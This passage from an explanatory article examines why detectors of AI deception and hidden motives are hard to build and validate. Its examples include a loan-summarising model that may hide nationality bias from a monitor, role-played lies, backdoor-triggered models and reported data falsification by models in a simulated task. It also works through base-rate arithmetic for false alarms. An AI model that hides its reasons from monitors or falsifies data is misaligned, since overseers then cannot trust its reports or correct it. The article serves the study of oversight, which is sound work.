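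Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may only have learned a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but would want more experiments before labelling the example.

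Role play also makes it hard to judge whether a model intends to deceive. Researchers often get a model to lie by describing a fictional situation. In one well-known test, the model plays a secret agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a detector that doesn't flag the answer may be working correctly, even though the test would count this as a miss.

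A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and kept to that claim under ordinary questioning. In the test with the secret agent, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini that it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was honest.

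The obvious solutions have problems of their own:

| Source of examples | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Statements that the model knows to be false | Someone still has to establish what the model believes |
| Chains of thought that admit deception | Every unspoken case counts as honest |
| Models trained to deceive | They may have learned a reflex, like the dog |

Labels taken from the chain of thought can be misleading. Suppose an agent is deceptive in 100 runs but admits it in its chain of thought in only 40. A detector catches 38 of these 40 and none of the other 60. Researchers who know only about the 40 would measure a success rate of 95%, although the true rate is 38%.

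These difficulties also affect the audit for hidden objectives. Marks and colleagues had a great advantage over most testers because they had put the objective in the model and so knew the right answer. But Smith and colleagues argue that determining a specially trained model's beliefs and motives is much like determining an ordinary model's. They mention models trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. A detector that recognises such a model may be picking up the model's response to the phrase, and might miss a motive that arose by itself.

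A purpose detector for the hospital would have the same problem. If someone instructs the agent to recruit patients, its purpose may be just to follow the instruction. If someone trains it to recruit, it may attach the label out of habit. If the hospital searches its old logs for real cases, it needs a way to recognise them, which is what the detector was supposed to provide.

### How often would an alarm be right?

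Suppose that somebody solved these problems and built a good detector. It catches 95% of runs with a bad motive and wrongly flags only 1% of runs with a good one. Bad motives are rare and occur in one run in 1,000. Among 100,000 runs, the numbers would be:

- 100 runs have a bad motive, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 runs have a good motive, and the detector flags 999 of them.

The share of alarms that are right is therefore

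95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. If the hospital withdrew an agent's access after every alarm, it would stop more than ten honest runs for each dishonest one.

The share depends heavily on how common bad motives are. The research organisation Apollo Research gave two models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If bad motives were as common as falsification was in these tests, the same detector would perform very differently:

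| Runs with a bad motive | Correct alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 34,200 | 640 | 98% |
| 0.17% | about 162 | about 998 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

So the same detector can work well on a badly behaved model but produce mostly false alarms on a better-behaved one.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad runs. If one run in 1,000 is bad, catching every bad run would still leave only 9% of alarms correct, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 runs with a good motive and no false alarms. They would also have to be sure that the motive was good in all 3,000.

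Two detectors could do better than one. If both had the error rates above and their errors were unrelated, about 90% of the runs flagged by both would involve a bad motive. But a monitor that reads the chain of thought and a detector that reads the model's activity could easily make the same mistake, for instance when an honest agent discusses recruitment to rule it out.

An alarm can still help staff decide which runs to examine. In the example with one bad run in 1,000, an alarm raises the probability of a bad motive from 0.1% to about 9%, and the hospital has 1,094 runs to examine instead of 100,000. Staff could then use records that the agent didn't write to check whether P's treatment had already ended and whether C was recruiting for a trial.
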